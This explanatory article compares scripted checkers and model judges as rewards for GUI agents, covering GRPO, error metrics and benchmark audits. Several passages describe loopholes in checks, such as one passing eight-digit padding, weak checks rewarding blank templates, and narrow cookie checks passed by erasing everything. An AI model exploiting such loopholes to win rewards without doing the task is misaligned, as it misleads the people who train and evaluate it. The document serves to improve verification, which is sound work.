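# Programmatic checkers and vision-language model judges as rewards for GUI agents

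## What a reward is for an agent that operates a screen

A GUI agent is a model that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. Many papers call it a computer-use agent. It receives a screenshot, outputs an action, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. Most current GUI agents are vision-language models, neural networks that take both images and text as input. Developers can train them to imitate recordings of people at work, but a recording covers only one version of an interface and one route through it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely.

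In a game, the rules supply the reward. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary apps and websites have no built-in score. Developers therefore have to build something that decides whether an attempt succeeded, usually a checker or a model judge. A checker is a script, written for one task, that inspects the state of the machine after the attempt. A model judge is a vision-language model that reads a recording of the attempt and returns a verdict. Both make mistakes, and an agent trained on either one learns from the wrong verdicts as well as the correct ones.

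*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 for every step before that, and that an attempt can take 50 to 200 steps. The agent therefore learns from a single verdict on the whole attempt, with no separate signal about which steps helped.

### One training episode

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks on the Ubuntu desktop. Every task has a configuration file that names a snapshot. A snapshot is a stored copy of the complete state of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. To start an episode, the environment restores the snapshot, copies in the files the task needs and opens the right applications. The agent therefore starts in the middle of a piece of work, as a human assistant often would.

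Next the agent receives an instruction in plain English and a screenshot. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a given pixel, and the machine carries it out and returns a new screenshot. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, or FAIL for a task it judges impossible, or when it reaches the step limit (15 in Xie and colleagues' experiments). The environment then performs any final steps, such as saving an open file, fetches the relevant files or settings, and runs the evaluation script, which returns a reward between 0 and 1. In training, the learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the machine returns to a clean snapshot. The trajectory is the record of the attempt, made up of the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down.

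The routine is the same for phones, with an emulator in place of the virtual machine. Rawles and colleagues fix the device (a Pixel 6 running Android 13) and the version of every app. They also set the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 at the start of each task, so that anything that depends on the date is the same in every run.

All this restoring and clicking is slow, so training systems run many machines at once. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a pool of 2,000 OSWorld virtual machines, and a run of 1,000 training steps still took about five days. Most of that time went to the attempts, while the hardware that updates the model was comparatively idle. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the OSWorld desktop in containers, which share the host's operating system kernel and need about a sixth of the memory. Even in containers, each attempt takes a lot of time and computing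 to produce a single reward.

### From eight attempts to one update

Many current systems turn rewards into updates with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. The standard method at the time, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to go. GRPO drops that network. It runs the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of attempt *i*, meaning how much better or worse it did than its group, is

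Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the actions in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other six, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless click in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the click that completed the task.

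The rarer outcome carries more weight per attempt. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would have counted for only +0.38 and the one failure for −2.65. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group, and *HybridCUA* (2026) filters such groups out of training.

The comparison is meaningful only if all eight attempts start from the same state. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) prepares a separate sandbox for each attempt in a group for this reason. The verdicts must also be correct. If the reward source in the first example wrongly passes one of the six failures, that attempt moves from −0.58 to +1.29, and the two real successes drop from +1.73 to +1.29.

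### One task, two verdicts

An agent might be told to "export this report as a PDF into Documents" while the report is open in a word processor. A programmatic checker might look for report.pdf in the Documents folder, open it and compare its text with the original, without using the screen. In a similar AndroidWorld task, the agent must create a drawing with a given name and save it in the Pictures folder, and the checker tests whether a file exists at that path. A model judge has no access to the disk. It returns success or failure based on the instruction, some or all of the screenshots and usually the list of actions.

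Now suppose the export dialog opens on Downloads, the last folder used, and the agent presses Export without changing it. The dialog closes and the report reappears with no error. The final screenshot looks exactly as it would after a correct export, so a judge could easily pass the attempt. A judge that also sees the earlier screenshot of the dialog might catch the mistake if the folder's name is legible. The checker finds no PDF in Documents and correctly returns 0. Where a file was saved is often hidden state, a fact about the machine that the screenshots do not show. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists file-system changes, application settings and background processes as places where the decisive evidence is often found.

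In another attempt, the agent picks the right folder but names the file after the report's title, "Annual review.pdf", and then opens Documents in the file manager, where the new PDF is visible. The instruction didn't specify a name, so the attempt is a success, and a judge looking at the last screenshot has good reason to pass it. The checker returns 0 because it can't find report.pdf. Cui and colleagues count misjudging tasks that have several valid solutions among the main weaknesses of hand-written checks.

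Either source can also make the opposite error. A checker that tested only whether the file exists would pass a blank PDF, and a judge could fail a correct export because nothing on the screen confirmed it.

### Where the two approaches came from

Hand-written tests for web agents were in use by 2023, when the benchmark WebArena paired each of its 812 tasks with one. In April 2024, Xie and colleagues extended the idea to a whole desktop, with 134 evaluation functions covering applications such as office software, email, a browser and an image editor. AndroidWorld followed in May, with 116 tasks across 20 phone apps. It randomizes names, dates and other task details, so each check has to work for a very large number of variants of its task.

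Model judges appeared at almost the same time. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang et al., April 2024) prompted models such as GPT-4V to decide whether an attempt had succeeded, in most experiments from only the instruction, the actions and the last screenshot. It also used a judge to pick out the good steps in an agent's own attempts and trained the agent to imitate them, which raised its score on a set of iPhone tasks from 8 to 14 out of 52. Two months later, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024) used a judge's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, rather than to choose steps to imitate. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave each attempt a 1 or 0 at the end, with up to 64 Android emulators running in parallel. The agent, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, improved from a 17.7% success rate to 67.2%, and the judge's average error against human annotators was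 2.8%. *DigiRL* trains the model to repeat actions that turned out better than expected, but does not use GRPO. By May 2025, *ARPO* had applied GRPO to OSWorld tasks, adding a store of past attempts for reuse, and raised the score of the open agent UI-TARS-1.5 by 6.4 points to 29.9%.

Agents have since improved greatly on these benchmarks. The best model in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.24% of the tasks, against about 72% for people. Zhou and colleagues later measured 78.7% for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark has also changed. The *OSWorld* project page lists a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026.

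### Counting the errors

A verdict can be wrong in two ways, by passing a failed attempt or by failing a successful one. A table of verdicts against true outcomes counts these errors separately. In the example below, a hypothetical judge has scored 100 attempts, 40 of which succeeded.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: success | 30 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 36 |
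| Verdict: failure | 10 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of success verdicts that are correct | 30/36 = 83% |
| Recall | Share of real successes that get a success verdict | 30/40 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of real failures that get a success verdict | 6/60 = 10% |
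| False negative rate | Share of real successes that get a failure verdict | 10/40 = 25% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | 84/100 = 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the truth beyond what chance would give | 0.66 |

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on how many failures the judge passes, but precision is a share of all the attempts it passes, while the false positive rate is a share of all failures. This difference matters when comparing studies. If the same judge scores 1,000 attempts from a weaker agent that succeeds 10% of the time, it passes 75 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Its false positive rate is still 10%, but its precision has fallen to 45%, so more than half of the attempts it rewards are failures.

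Published figures show the same effect. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports a judge with a false positive rate of 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. The judge's precision was 68.2% on OSWorld but only 42.9% on ScienceBoard. Its recall was also lower on ScienceBoard (60% against 75%), but most of the gap in precision arises because the agent succeeded less often there. The published rates imply that about 44% of the OSWorld attempts had succeeded, compared with about 24% of those on ScienceBoard.

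Accuracy has a similar weakness. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a judge that always answers "failure" is 90% accurate and useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to its own rate of success verdicts:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the table, the judge passes 36% of attempts and 40% actually succeeded, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.528, and κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that always answers "failure" would score 0. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, cite WebVoyager's early judge for web tasks, which agreed with people on 85.3% of attempts and had a kappa of 0.70.

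### What counts as the truth

The table's columns require knowing which attempts really succeeded. In practice, this "truth" is either labels from people who looked at the attempts or the verdict of a checker. Studies differ in which they use, and Pan and colleagues used both in one paper. Their GPT-4V judge reached 80.6% accuracy on WebArena, measured against the benchmark's hand-written tests, and 90.6% on Android, measured against human judgment. The tasks also differed, so the gap does not show that judges evaluate phone screens more accurately than web pages.

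If the checker's verdict is treated as the truth, the renamed PDF is recorded as a false positive for the judge, which passed a valid attempt that the script rejected. Such cases are common enough to distort results. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert labels for more than 1,300 attempts by web agents and found that scripted checks rejected many valid ones. On that benchmark, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports an overall precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% for the scripts. A flawless judge measured against those scripts would appear to have a precision of only 55.9%, because the scripts rejected the rest of the valid attempts.

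Human labels can also be wrong. Experts labelling the AgentRewardBench attempts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, according to Rosset and colleagues. Annotators who see only the screenshots, like the judge, can't see the system's hidden state, and Cui and colleagues note that even human evaluators struggle when the evidence is there. An annotator could pass the attempt that put the PDF in Downloads, as the judge did, and the table would then count the judge's mistake as a true positive.

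## How a scripted check reads the machine, and the verdicts it gets wrong

One OSWorld task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the Chrome browser. A cookie is a small record that a website stores on a visitor's computer to recognise the visitor later. Screenshots are poor evidence that the deletion worked because Chrome keeps its cookies in a file that it rarely displays, but a script can read that file directly.

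### The parts of a checker

The setup in the cookie task's configuration file has to leave some Amazon cookies in Chrome. Otherwise an agent that did nothing would pass.

After the agent stops and the environment performs any final steps, a function called a getter copies the information the check needs out of the virtual machine. In the cookie task, it fetches Chrome's cookie data. Other getters fetch an edited spreadsheet, a settings file or the text of an element in an open window.

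Finally, an evaluator function compares what the getter returned with what the task's author expected. For the cookie task, it tests whether Amazon's cookies are gone, and the result becomes the score. Some evaluators return a fractional score for partly finished work. On the 30 impossible tasks, an agent earns its score by outputting FAIL.

Every desktop program stores its data in its own way, so writing getters can take ingenuity. Xie and colleagues open debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player, add extensions to the VS Code editor, and sometimes need reverse-engineering tools, for example to decrypt account data in the Thunderbird email program. AndroidWorld's checks are easier to write because many phone apps keep their records in small databases, and Android stores its system settings where a single command can read them. A script can verify a new calendar entry by looking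 in the calendar app's database for a row with the right title and time, and it can verify that Bluetooth is off by reading one setting. The same few functions can therefore serve many tasks.

### What direct access to the machine buys

A script gives the same score whenever it reads the same files, but a model judge may not. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, gave a judge three identical copies of one output. The judge scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the researchers' script gave all three the same score. In GRPO, such a judge would reinforce one attempt and discourage another identical to it.

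Scripts also take little compute to run, since they compare a few values without calling a model, though writing them takes a lot of work. They can read hidden state, such as the cookie data, which a judge can only infer from the screen.

A scripted check is less repeatable when the right answer lies outside the machine. Some OSWorld tasks ask for live facts, such as the number of citations a paper has received. Their getters fetch the current value from a website during the evaluation. This keeps the expected answer up to date, but the verdict depends on the website as well as the machine.

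### Correct work that fails the check

A checker's author has to decide in advance what a finished task looks like, and agents produce valid results that the author did not anticipate. *AgentRewardBench* describes a WebArena question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the check accepted only the park's name by itself.

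Checks on files have the same problem. One OSWorld task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once also changes the empty line, while selecting them one at a time does not. Both methods follow the instruction, but the original reference solution did not allow for both. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the group that created OSWorld, gives this example and explains how the lab dealt with more than 300 reported problems.

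XLANG Lab changed the check instead of the task where it could. Some checks now include several reference solutions and give full marks for matching any of them. Others ignore differences that don't affect the content, such as a missing dollar sign in a column of prices, or accept a range of shades for a colour.

The error is worst when the task's author wrongly believed the task was impossible. One task asked for a custom background in VS Code. The author marked it infeasible because the built-in options were not enough, so the expected response was to give up. An agent that installed an extension and set the background would score 0, while an agent that declared the task impossible would score 1.

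Longer tasks leave more room for this kind of disagreement. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Shi and colleagues criticise two of its checks. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar, and it scores zero for a small difference in formatting or timing, just as it would for not trying. In the other, the agent goes through some emails, tells the right approval letter apart from similar-looking ones and puts together a checklist that spans ten files. The checker makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. One of the strongest models got 0 and two weaker models got 1.

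Neither example proves that a verdict was wrong. A meeting at the wrong time may well be a failure, and a strong model can fail a task that a weaker one completes. The checklist is a clearer problem for training, because if eight attempts each narrowly fail, they all score 0 and give GRPO no training signal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that OSWorld 2.0 also reports partial completion.

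### Stale websites and broken tasks

Some checks were correct when written but became wrong later. One OSWorld task relied on a button on speedtest.net that exported results as a CSV file, and the site later removed the button. Other checks read a web page's structure and stopped working when the site's owners redesigned the page. XLANG Lab rewrote some of these to read the page's URL instead. It also extended booking periods that had run out and replaced some websites that blocked automated visitors.

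Tasks on live websites go out of date quickly. *An Illusion of Progress?* sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks published in 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

WebArena avoids this by hosting its own copies of websites, but its answer key contains mistakes. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for browsers, desktops and phones, lists corrections to 71 WebArena tasks. One task's answer key gave the number of orders as 24 when it was 21, so an agent that counted correctly would have failed.

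Faults in the setup are harder to find because they appear only in some runs. In one OSWorld task, the user wants a screenshot inserted at the cursor's position in a document. The setup puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the keypresses come too early and the cursor lands elsewhere. The agent can then follow the instruction exactly and put the picture where the check does not expect it. During training, this could happen in only some of a group's eight attempts, so the reward would partly depend on how fast the program opened. XLANG Lab changed the setup to wait for files to open. Xie and colleagues also let developers leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, because network changes can break the setup of those tasks.

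Other tasks have no clear right answer, or no right answer at all. A "purple background" could be light or dark purple. An agent asked to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable could reasonably report either success or that the task is impossible. Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

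### Conditions that nobody wrote a check for

A checker passes bad work when it doesn't test everything the task requires. If the cookie check looked only for Amazon's cookies, an agent that erased every cookie in the browser would pass. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired edition of WebArena, describes a task in which an agent had to retrieve some data, but the original check tested only whether it had reached the page containing the data.

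Loose text matching has a similar effect. *Surfer 2* counts 176 WebArena tasks in which the answer must include a given phrase, and 45 that require an exact match. An answer that listed several guesses could pass the phrase check if one of them was right. The exact-match check fails answers like the sentence about Acadia.

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced this matching with comparisons suited to the type of data, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For tasks that change something on a website, the new checks verify the site's stored data. Agents must also state whether they were retrieving data, changing it or only navigating, which catches the agent that reached the right page and stopped. On the one agent tested, the revision reduced false negatives by about 11%.

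*Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the checkers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work on Windows and Linux machines. Tests confirmed that 27 of the 82 accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. Of the 158 faults the audit recorded, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict. For example, the checker for a genetics task did not penalize listing genes that did not belong in the answer, and the checker for an option-pricing task did not check one of the required results. The auditors worked from the checkers' source code, so these numbers don't show how often agents ran into the faults.

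Shi and colleagues tested checkers written by coding models for the same weakness. They took 38 finished pieces of work and changed the most important number in each. None of the checkers failed the altered version, and 25 of them still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with so many correct items that the score dropped by no more than 10.7%. Partial credit can therefore reduce a fatal mistake to a small deduction.

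### How often the verdicts are wrong

In *AgentRewardBench*, six experts labeled attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. They reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots were not enough. Against these labels, the scripts had an overall precision of 83.8% and recall of 55.9%, so about one in six of the attempts they passed had failed, and they rejected 44% of the real successes. On the same attempts, model judges tended to make the opposite error and pass failed attempts.

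Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 attempts that scripts had scored as failed, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld-Verified. Two models labelled all of them. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' answers. According to the final labels, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the attempts the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Another 3.3% remained unclear.

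| Benchmark | Precision of the scripts' passes, against expert labels | Failure verdicts found wrong in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 79.0% | 5 of 23 |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 3 of 23 |
| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 5 of 23 (all broken tasks) |
| WorkArena | 100% | 0 of 24 |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | not sampled |
| OSWorld-Verified | not included | 10 of 57 (2 of them broken tasks) |

Differences in the tasks and checks could plausibly explain the spread between benchmarks. WorkArena's tasks take place in business software, and its scripts compare the fields of stored records, which usually have one correct value. AssistantBench asks questions about the open web and compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Its agents ran into CAPTCHAs and a search engine that had stopped working. The samples are small, though, and finding no errors in 24 verdicts is compatible with a true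 error rate of about one in ten. The attempts in the OSWorld row came from the repaired version, which had more than 300 fixes, but eight of the 57 failure verdicts were still wrong because the agent had done the task.

A recall of 55.9% and an error rate of 15.3% are hard to compare because they have different denominators. On WebArena, the experts counted about 38 successes per 100 attempts, averaged over the four agents, and the scripts passed 26. With a precision of 79%, about 21 of those passes were correct, so the scripts missed roughly 18 of the 38 successes, nearly half. The scripts gave 74 failure verdicts in total, so about 24% of them were wrong, close to the 5 in 23 that Dong and colleagues found.

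A more recent audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), ran a stronger agent, GPT 5.5, on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations and had people review every failure. The reviewers found 9 to 14 more successes per configuration, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These made up 15.5% to 24.6% of all successes after correction.

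Errors on this scale can change which agent or method looks better. In one of Gan and colleagues' comparisons, raising the limit from 15 steps to 25 appeared to reduce the agent's successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so almost all of the apparent drop came from the checker's errors. In *AgentRewardBench*, the scripts ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, by 29.5% to 25.6%, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher, by 42.3% to 33.3%.

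*SEEKJUDGE* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) compared scripts with a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two gave opposite verdicts on 71 of about 1,000 attempts. A human reviewer checked all 71 without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the judge on 48. By that count, the scripts were wrong on about 5% of attempts. The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed the attempts on which the script and the judge agreed, and both may sometimes have been wrong.

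There is much less evidence about wrong passes. Dong et al. and Gan et al. reviewed only failures, so neither could find a wrong pass. The precision figures from *AgentRewardBench* are the best available measurement, but they cover only web tasks. For desktop software, the 91 lenient faults in *Veritas* suggest that wrong passes should be audited separately.

As with the renamed PDF, an apparent false positive from another verifier can be the script's error. *VeriCUA* tested a verifier on live OSWorld attempts and counted 28 apparent false positives. In about 18 of them, the agent had succeeded but the official script had failed it.

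## What checkers cost to write, and attempts to generate them

OSWorld's creators spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its first release in April 2024. That is over an hour for each of the 369 tasks, not counting the time spent writing them. XLANG Lab then spent hundreds more hours on maintenance, but users still found about 300 problems, which led to OSWorld-Verified. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing the problems, or more than a working day on each if all ten worked full-time.

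Reinforcement learning can use far more tasks than a benchmark contains. *CUA-Gym* estimates that an expert needs hours to write one task by hand, including the instruction, the starting state and the check. Its training run used 10,858 tasks. Even at two hours each, writing them would take one person more than ten years of full-time work.

### Why the work has to be repeated

A getter written for one program can rarely be reused for another, and each file format has its own pitfalls. *CUA-Gym* lists some for spreadsheets. By default, the Python library that reads the workbooks returns a formula's text. It can return the result only if a spreadsheet program has already opened the file and stored the value. The showDropDown setting hides the dropdown arrow when it is switched on. An author who doesn't know these details can easily write a check that rejects correct work.

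A check can also stop matching the program it inspects. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for the photo program darktable that relied on an outdated database layout. An agent had correctly tagged three photos, but the check looked for the tag in the wrong file, so its query failed and it marked four of the task's ten conditions as unmet.

The instruction, the starting state and the check also have to agree. If a check looks for a sheet called "IDs" but the setup script names it "Staff", every attempt scores 0. Anyone who changes one of them has to review the other two.

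### Results that a script cannot check

Some results depend on appearance. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a script can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not detect whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one condition of this kind and left them out of their benchmark. Shi and colleagues likewise leave visual layout, reasoning and nuances of meaning to a judge.

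When an agent acts on a live account, the record that shows whether it succeeded is often on a company's server. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mini-apps, which are small programs for services such as food delivery that run inside the messaging app WeChat. They had no access to the servers' data, so they used a model judge when training on the real apps. Live services also require logins, limit how often a visitor can act, and offer no way to restore an earlier state between attempts.

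Checkers also cannot score stored trajectories once the virtual machine is gone, because their getters have no state to read. *UI-Mate* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, defines success by the machine's final state and notes that the trajectory alone cannot show whether an attempt succeeded. The team used a judge to filter recorded attempts for supervised training and kept scripted checks for reinforcement learning, where the machine is still running when the attempt ends.

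### Generating a task together with its check

*CUA-Gym* uses coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to write its checkers. One of its published tasks is to write a spreadsheet formula that uses the TEXT function to pad employee numbers with leading zeros to five digits.

The pipeline first writes the instruction and describes the files it requires, based on the software's documentation and on research into how people use the software. A coordinating agent then starts two virtual machines. An agent called the generator runs a script on one machine to create the starting state, a workbook with the numbers 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15 in column A and nothing below the heading in column B. It runs a script on the other machine to create the finished state, with formulas such as =TEXT(A2,"00000") in column B.

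Another agent, the discriminator, writes the check. It can read the instruction and query both machines, but it can't see the generator's scripts. *CUA-Gym* separates the two roles because an agent that wrote both parts would tend to check whether someone had repeated its own construction steps rather than whether the task was done. The check for the padding task gives 0.4 points for a suitable formula in the first row, 0.3 for the other four rows and 0.3 for references to the right cells.

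The system then scans the check for six forbidden patterns, such as returning a success without inspecting anything or awarding points just because a file exists. The task moves on if the scan finds none of these patterns, both setup scripts run without errors, and the check returns exactly 0 on the starting state and 1 on the finished state. Otherwise the discriminator explains the problem and the agents try again. The pipeline drops a task that still fails after five rounds.

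The tasks then went through two filters. First, a panel of language models voted on whether each task was clear, feasible and hard to cheat, and rejected about 3,100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the remaining tasks, with a model judge giving a second opinion on the check. This removed another 1,278 tasks that were either trivial for Sonnet or beyond its ability. The final collection has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, so the filters removed about 12% of the tasks the two agents had accepted.

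*CUA-Gym* trained two open Qwen3.5 models on part of the collection, after a warm-up on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model scored about 53% after the warm-up, so its improvement came from the reinforcement learning. Gains were smaller on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training set. The smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% there, and the larger from 54.0% to 56.0%. Each of the largest runs used a single random seed. The results show that agents can learn from generated checks, but not how well the same agents would have done with hand-written ones.

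### Zero at the start, one at the end

*UI-Mate* turns the comparison of the two machines into a formal rule for every training task:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

Here R is the check, E₀ is the starting state and E* is a reference solution, a finished state that the task's author knows to be correct. The rule excludes checks that reject the reference solution and checks that reward an agent for doing nothing. Shi and colleagues report that blank templates and unedited files can score over 80% when checks are weak.

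The Tencent team adopted *CUA-Gym*'s separation between generator and check writer but regards it as a minimum, because the reference solution and the check can share the same misunderstanding. The team therefore also tries each check on a plausible but incorrect version of the finished work, which the check should reject, and on a different valid solution, which it should accept. If a check fails either test, the system repairs the task and runs all the tests again. The system also looks for faults that appear only when agents attempt the task.

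The resulting 27-billion-parameter agent scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Its training combined supervised learning, reinforcement learning and a balanced mix of tasks, so the score does not isolate the effect of the extra tests.

### Applications built to be checked

Cao and colleagues get around the inaccessible servers by imitating the apps. An existing agent attempts a task in the real mini-app, and a coding model uses the screenshots to write a small web application with only the functions that the task needs. The same model adds a function that calculates the reward from the application's own variables. For the instruction to order a beef burger without onions, the example formula is

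r = α · [burger in cart] + (1 − α) · [no onion in cart]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and α sets their relative weight. With α at 0.5, a burger with onions scores 0.5, and so does an empty cart, since it contains no onion. The formula as written would therefore break *UI-Mate*'s rule that the starting state scores 0.

To test each application, the model writes a script that performs the ideal sequence of actions and confirms that the reward responds. The model had up to five tries per application, and 17.35% of the 1,118 applications never passed. Cao and colleagues kept the failed ones so that agents in the imitation apps would train on the same tasks as agents in the real apps. The set cost $302.12 to generate, or about 27 cents per application.

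They trained an agent with GRPO on 969 of the applications and then had people assess it on 149 other tasks in real mini-apps.

| Training | Tasks completed in the real apps |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.91% (55 of 149) |
| Real apps, judge's verdicts | 40.94% (61) |
| Imitation apps, judge's verdicts | 41.61% (62) |
| Imitation apps, reward from program state | 42.28% (63) |

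In the imitation apps, the results from training with the two kinds of reward differ by one task, which is far too small a difference to show that reading program state trains a better agent. The cost saving is much clearer. Cao and colleagues estimate that 12 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost more than $28,000 in the real apps, almost all of it for renting phones.

*CUA-Gym* also uses imitations, but its 94 web applications are reusable. Each can serve many tasks because it can start with different data, such as an empty inbox or a backlog of messages. A check can request a list of everything that has changed since the start. The imitations leave out logins, network delays and rate limits, so agents don't practice handling them.

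### Repairing checks with real attempts

Wei and colleagues generate checks for whole applications. For each of 33 desktop programs, a coding agent writes an average of 17.7 commands that report the program's state. Each task combines several of these commands, and the benchmark's 1,000 tasks average 6.9 checks each. Correcting one command corrects every task that uses it, which reduces maintenance.

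To find faulty checks, the researchers had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the scripted checks' verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on at least one condition in 159 attempts, and in 76 of these the check was at fault. An automated repair process, which could change the checks but not the tasks or the recorded results, fixed 68 of the 76 within three rounds, including the darktable check.

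On 120 human-labelled attempts, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with the human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. A model judge agreed with the human verdicts on only 95 of the 120 (79%). A judge can therefore help improve checks that are more accurate than it is, because each disagreement identifies a specific case to investigate. A fault in a check stays hidden if the judge misses it too. Wei and colleagues used the finished checks to evaluate agents, not to train them.

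### Why a correct answer is a weak test

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested checks that agents wrote without a reference solution. They ran each check on a hidden set of valid and invalid solutions, 4,993 in total. The 222 tasks involve calling software tools, changing records in simulated services such as a bank or a shop, and fixing code. None involves operating a graphical interface, so the error rates may not apply to GUI agents.

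Across the 19 models tested, the checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Many checks caught invalid solutions only because they rejected everything. In a separate set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote checks for all 222 tasks in each of four settings. In each setting, 68 to 75 of the checks rejected every solution, and these accounted for 93.3% to 95.5% of all false rejections.

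In one such check, for a banking task, the agent listed the tools that a solution could use but left out a permitted one that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the check rejected them. The agent had tested the check on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the tool either, so the test could not have revealed the mistake. For half of the 16 faulty checks that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the agent had tested only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. For the other half, it had never seen the check accept a complete solution.

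Requiring checkers to pass a valid reference solution would catch any that reject everything. It would not catch checkers like those that Shi and colleagues tested, which still passed documents with a corrupted key number. All 603 checkers that their coding models wrote had given the reference answers full marks.

Testing a checker on a reference answer shows only that it accepts that one solution. A script that gave every document full marks would also pass. Testing that the checker rejects the starting state as well helps less than it might seem, because an untouched file differs from a finished one in so many ways that even a crude checker can tell them apart.

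*CUA-Gym*'s check for the padding task is an example. It requires the formula to begin with =TEXT( and to contain five zeros in a row. Applying the published script to four versions of column B gives these scores:

| Formula, adapted to each row | Result for 42 | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | blank | No | 0 |
| =TEXT(A2,"00000") | 00042 | Yes | 1 |
| =TEXT(A2,"00000000") | 00000042 | No | 1 |
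| =IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000")) | 00042 | Yes | 0.3 |

The check correctly scores the starting state and the reference solution, so it met the pipeline's conditions. But it also gives full marks for eight-digit numbers, because eight zeros contain five zeros, and it marks down a correct formula that leaves blank rows blank, because that formula begins with IF.

Testing the check on corrupted answers would expose its leniency. The tester copies the reference solution, makes it wrong, for example by changing the number of zeros, and runs the check again. If the score stays at 1, the check needs fixing before any agent trains on it.

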